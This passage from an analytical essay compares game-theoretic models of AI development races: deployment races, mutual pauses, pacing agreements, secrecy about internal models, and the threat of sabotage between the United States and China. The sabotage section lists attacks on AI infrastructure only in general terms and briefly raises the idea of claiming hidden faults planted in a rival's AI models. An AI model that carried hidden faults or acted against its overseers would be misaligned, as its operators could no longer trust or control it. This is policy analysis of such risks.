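The term with $D$ is the same whether a side leads or follows, so it cancels when the side compares the two. Suppose $V = 100$, $I = 10$, $\pi = 0.5$, $D = 200$ and $S = 0$. Leading is worth −60 and following is worth −100, so both sides rush to deploy an AI even though each expects it to leave them worse off. If the catastrophe is five times as bad ($D = 1000$), leading is worth −460 and following −500, so leading is still better by 40. Tan calls the range in which both sides rush despite expecting to be worse off the "suicide region". With $D = 200$, it covers any $V$ between 20 and 220, and a larger $D$ raises the upper end.

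Concern about safety can intensify the race. If a side thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, deploying first also reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by $0.1 \times 200 = 20$. This raises that side's advantage from leading from 40 to 60, and the increase is larger when $D$ is larger.

The weak point is that Tan compares only leading and following. If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −60. Tan leaves this out because the race is already under way and each side expects the other to deploy anyway. That may be true of the last few days of a race, but it takes for granted that the rivals can't stop. In Tan's set-up, safety also improves with time spent on research. If waiting made the rival's AI safer, or persuaded the rival to wait as well, $D$ would no longer cancel.

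Changing the prize reverses Tan's result. In the example, neither side gains by deploying first if the follower gets at least 40% of the value. A penalty of 80 on whoever deploys an unsafe AI would also be enough to remove the gain, because the follower doesn't pay it. For each side to make the choice that is best for both together, the penalty would have to be $2D$, or 400. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe in advance.

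*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets the winner's advantage $W$ vary and reaches a more hopeful answer. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth $1 - W$, so the winner takes everything when $W = 1$. Both sides lose $C$ in a catastrophe. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. The chance of winning is a logistic function of the gap in capability, and $\sigma$ sets how unpredictable the result is. A country that races against one that pauses gets a boost.

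The size of that boost explains why nobody wants to pause alone. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a country that pauses while an equal rival races has only an 18% chance of winning. In this model, the American Enterprise Institute is therefore right that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." A mutual pause can still be stable if $C$ is large enough. The values in the table come from the formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix.

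| Winner's advantage (W) | Unpredictability (σ) | Leader's chance of winning | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Mutual pause is the only stable result if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 75% | 2.9 | 3.9 |

When $C$ is between the values in the last two columns, each side will pause if it trusts the other to pause and will race if it doesn't. A smaller winner's advantage or a less predictable contest makes pausing easier, for much the same reason that a lower $m$ reduces spending. In the last row, where one country has a lead, the country behind will give up its chance of overtaking only to avoid a worse catastrophe. But once $C$ passes 3.9, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, and the rival then pauses too.

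Anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction would presumably put $C$ far above 9. Governments may not, and the model depends on what they believe. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024 as signs that the perceived cost is rising. These show concern among researchers, voters and some officials, but they don't show that a government has decided losing control of AI would be worse than losing to China. A "pause" in this model also still lets one side develop superintelligence, only without the risk, so the model does not test whether rivals would give up the technology for decades.

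The two papers differ over $C$ and $D$ because in Roussel and colleagues' model a side can lower the risk of catastrophe by holding back, while in Tan's it can't.

### Rivals who watch each other

Both of those models reduce the race to a single decision. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Developing more advanced technology carries a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm's market share depends on its lead, and a parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly. If both firms see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress equals the risk of disaster.

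That limit changes a lot as the contest gets steeper. The table uses one of the paper's parameter sets, with the chance of disaster calculated for firms that reach the limit.

| γ | Market share of a firm one unit ahead | Furthest the technology can go | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 4.7 | 94% |

The parameters are invented, so the percentages are not forecasts. But competition for market share more than triples the danger in the model, even though the firms know the risk exactly and have perfect information about each other.

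A firm that stops racing first falls behind until its rival notices, and if that takes too long, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In the paper's example, which has a high risk of disaster and a low discount rate of 0.1 per period, this happens only if the average delay exceeds 15 periods. Doubt about whether the rival will stop is a bigger problem. With an average delay of two periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational enough to stop. Between 9% and roughly 17%, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection can make matters worse in this range, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks towards zero as they trust each other more.

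*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. It starts from Amodei's call in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI down so that safety research can keep up. Safety advances at a fixed speed $g$, and capability at a speed of at most 1. There is no risk until the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit is $e^{\alpha A - \beta B}$, where $A$ is its own capability and $B$ its rival's, so returns to its own progress increase without limit.

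If the risk of disaster is a constant $\lambda$ a year whenever capability is ahead of safety, the results depend on two cutoffs:

- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms can't sustain a slowdown, because racing pays better even if both do it.
- Between that and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival races, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

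Suppose racing against a rival that makes no progress raises a firm's profit by 50% a year ($\alpha = 0.5$), a rival's progress lowers it by 45% a year ($\beta = 0.45$), and safety moves at half the top speed. The cutoffs are then 2.5% and 25% a year. The second is high because a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up a lot of profit. A larger $\beta$ makes pacing easier because firms that both race cancel more of each other's gains.

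Companies can also hide their progress by keeping their best models private. If a firm's internal models stay secret for a time $L$, it can break a slowdown and build a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival reacts. The rival can match its speed after that but can't close the gap. With the same figures and a discount rate of 10%, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than this:

| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
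|---|---|
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |

At a 3% risk, a company that keeps its best model private for four months could profitably break the agreement. At 10%, breaking it would be unprofitable even with nearly four years of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies let outside evaluators such as METR track their internal models, which would shorten the period of secrecy without requiring an earlier release.

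### Why the models disagree

| Model | Winner's advantage | Main result | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity, from 0 to 1 | Teams give up safety for speed, most of all in a close race | A larger lead or lower enmity |
| Tan | Follower gets almost nothing | A worse catastrophe doesn't deter deployment | Sharing the prize, or a penalty only the deployer pays |
| Roussel and colleagues | Adjustable, from none to everything | Mutual pause is stable if catastrophe is costly enough | A larger winner's advantage or a more predictable contest |
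| *Racing to Ruin* | Market share depends on the lead | Firms stop, but later if the contest is steeper | Slow detection or very low trust |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Profit grows exponentially with capability | Low risk brings racing, and higher risk allows pacing | Long secrecy about internal models |

The models reach different conclusions about information because they differ in whether racers can react to each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more makes a race more dangerous. Their teams choose only once, so they can use what they know only to work out how much safety they need to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that information helps, because their firms can answer a rival's restraint with their own, provided they can see it. Real companies change their plans every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's models are more realistic on this point.

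In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries are more willing to pause when it is harder to predict who would win, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy about what rivals are doing makes firms less willing to pause. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues for using both effects. No country can be confident that its AI would beat a rival's in war, because neither side knows what weapons and countermeasures AI will produce, but rivals could still reduce secrecy by letting each other verify specific limits.

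None of the five models tests its payoff against data, and only *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes increasing returns to a firm's own capability throughout. In all five, the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing drives the race.

### Sabotage

In the models so far, the follower can only race or give up, but it could also attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, and called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. In his review, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with China and the United States as the example. China would have to expect that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless. It would then have to delay the American project by at least six months, and the United States would have to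 back down rather than risk a world war.

China could launch cyberattacks on training runs, hire criminals to cut cables, fire missiles at data centres or, at the extreme, set off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across much of the United States. A six-month delay would erase nearly all of the US lead, which ChinaTalk puts at six or seven months.

Delaney gives the three steps probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, or about 25% for all three. These are one analyst's guesses, and the last two depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to escalate. He also lists good reasons for doubt. China might prefer to copy or steal the leading models. America could also build up gradually without ever provoking an attack, because there is no clear line for it to cross. But the lack of a line can also deter America, which wouldn't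 know how far it could safely go.

The threat of sabotage limits what a lead is worth. For both the convex and concave payoffs, suppose a leader is three units ahead and could extend the lead to five, but doing so gives the rival a chance $q$ of destroying the whole lead.

| Payoff | Stop at three | Reach five | Leader should stop if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 36 | 100 | 64% |
| Concave | 84 | 100 | 16% |

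With increasing returns, the rival has more to fear from the leader's last two units and more reason to attack, but the leader also has more reason to take the chance, so a confrontation is more likely. The risk of war could still stop the leader. If a nuclear war would reduce its payoff by 2,000, as in the earlier example, each percentage point of risk lowers its expected payoff by 20. With $q$ at 30%, the expected payoff from going on is 70 before accounting for war, so the leader does better to stop at three if the risk of war is above 1.7%.

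A widespread belief in increasing returns can lower the real return to a lead, even if the belief is wrong. Suppose the true payoff is concave but the rival thinks it is convex. The rival attacks because it expects the last two units to be decisive, and it has a 30% chance of success. The leader then gets 70 on average from going on, when it could have kept 84 by stopping.

American leaders have done a lot to spread that belief. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American efforts to win could start the race that American leaders fear. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that if one side became confident of winning, the other might see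 a threat to its existence and use nuclear weapons against its rival's data centres.

### The case for racing anyway

Supporters of racing can reply that a determined leader could protect itself from sabotage by putting data centres underground, spreading training across many sites and promising severe retaliation. Washington might also decide that Beijing was bluffing, since many of China's "final warnings" have come to little. Delaney answers that AI chips are concentrated in a few places today, and that protecting them would take time and money, which might let China catch up. China could also claim to have planted hidden faults in American models, and even a false claim might make the American military hesitate to rely on them.

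Promises not to abuse a lead could reduce the rival's fear, but they are hard to make binding. Delaney suggests that America could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI that lacks that rule. A government that wanted superintelligence for its military power would probably not accept these restrictions.

Another reply is that a large lead makes the leader safer. Aschenbrenner argues that America needs one so that it can use some of it to work on safety when the technology becomes dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, since the leader's safety rises with its lead. But Armstrong and colleagues take the lead as given. If America spends more to lengthen its lead and China does the same, the lead can stay the same while both end up with less money and less safety, as the equal rivals do in the spending contest.

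The argument is stronger if China would race at full speed whatever America did. America would then give up its lead by slowing down without making China any more careful, and Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway would be close to the truth. Whether China would do so depends partly on its beliefs, which American policy affects. A leader that meant to use its lead time for safety work could show this by letting outsiders inspect its unreleased models, though this would also show its rival how far ahead it was.
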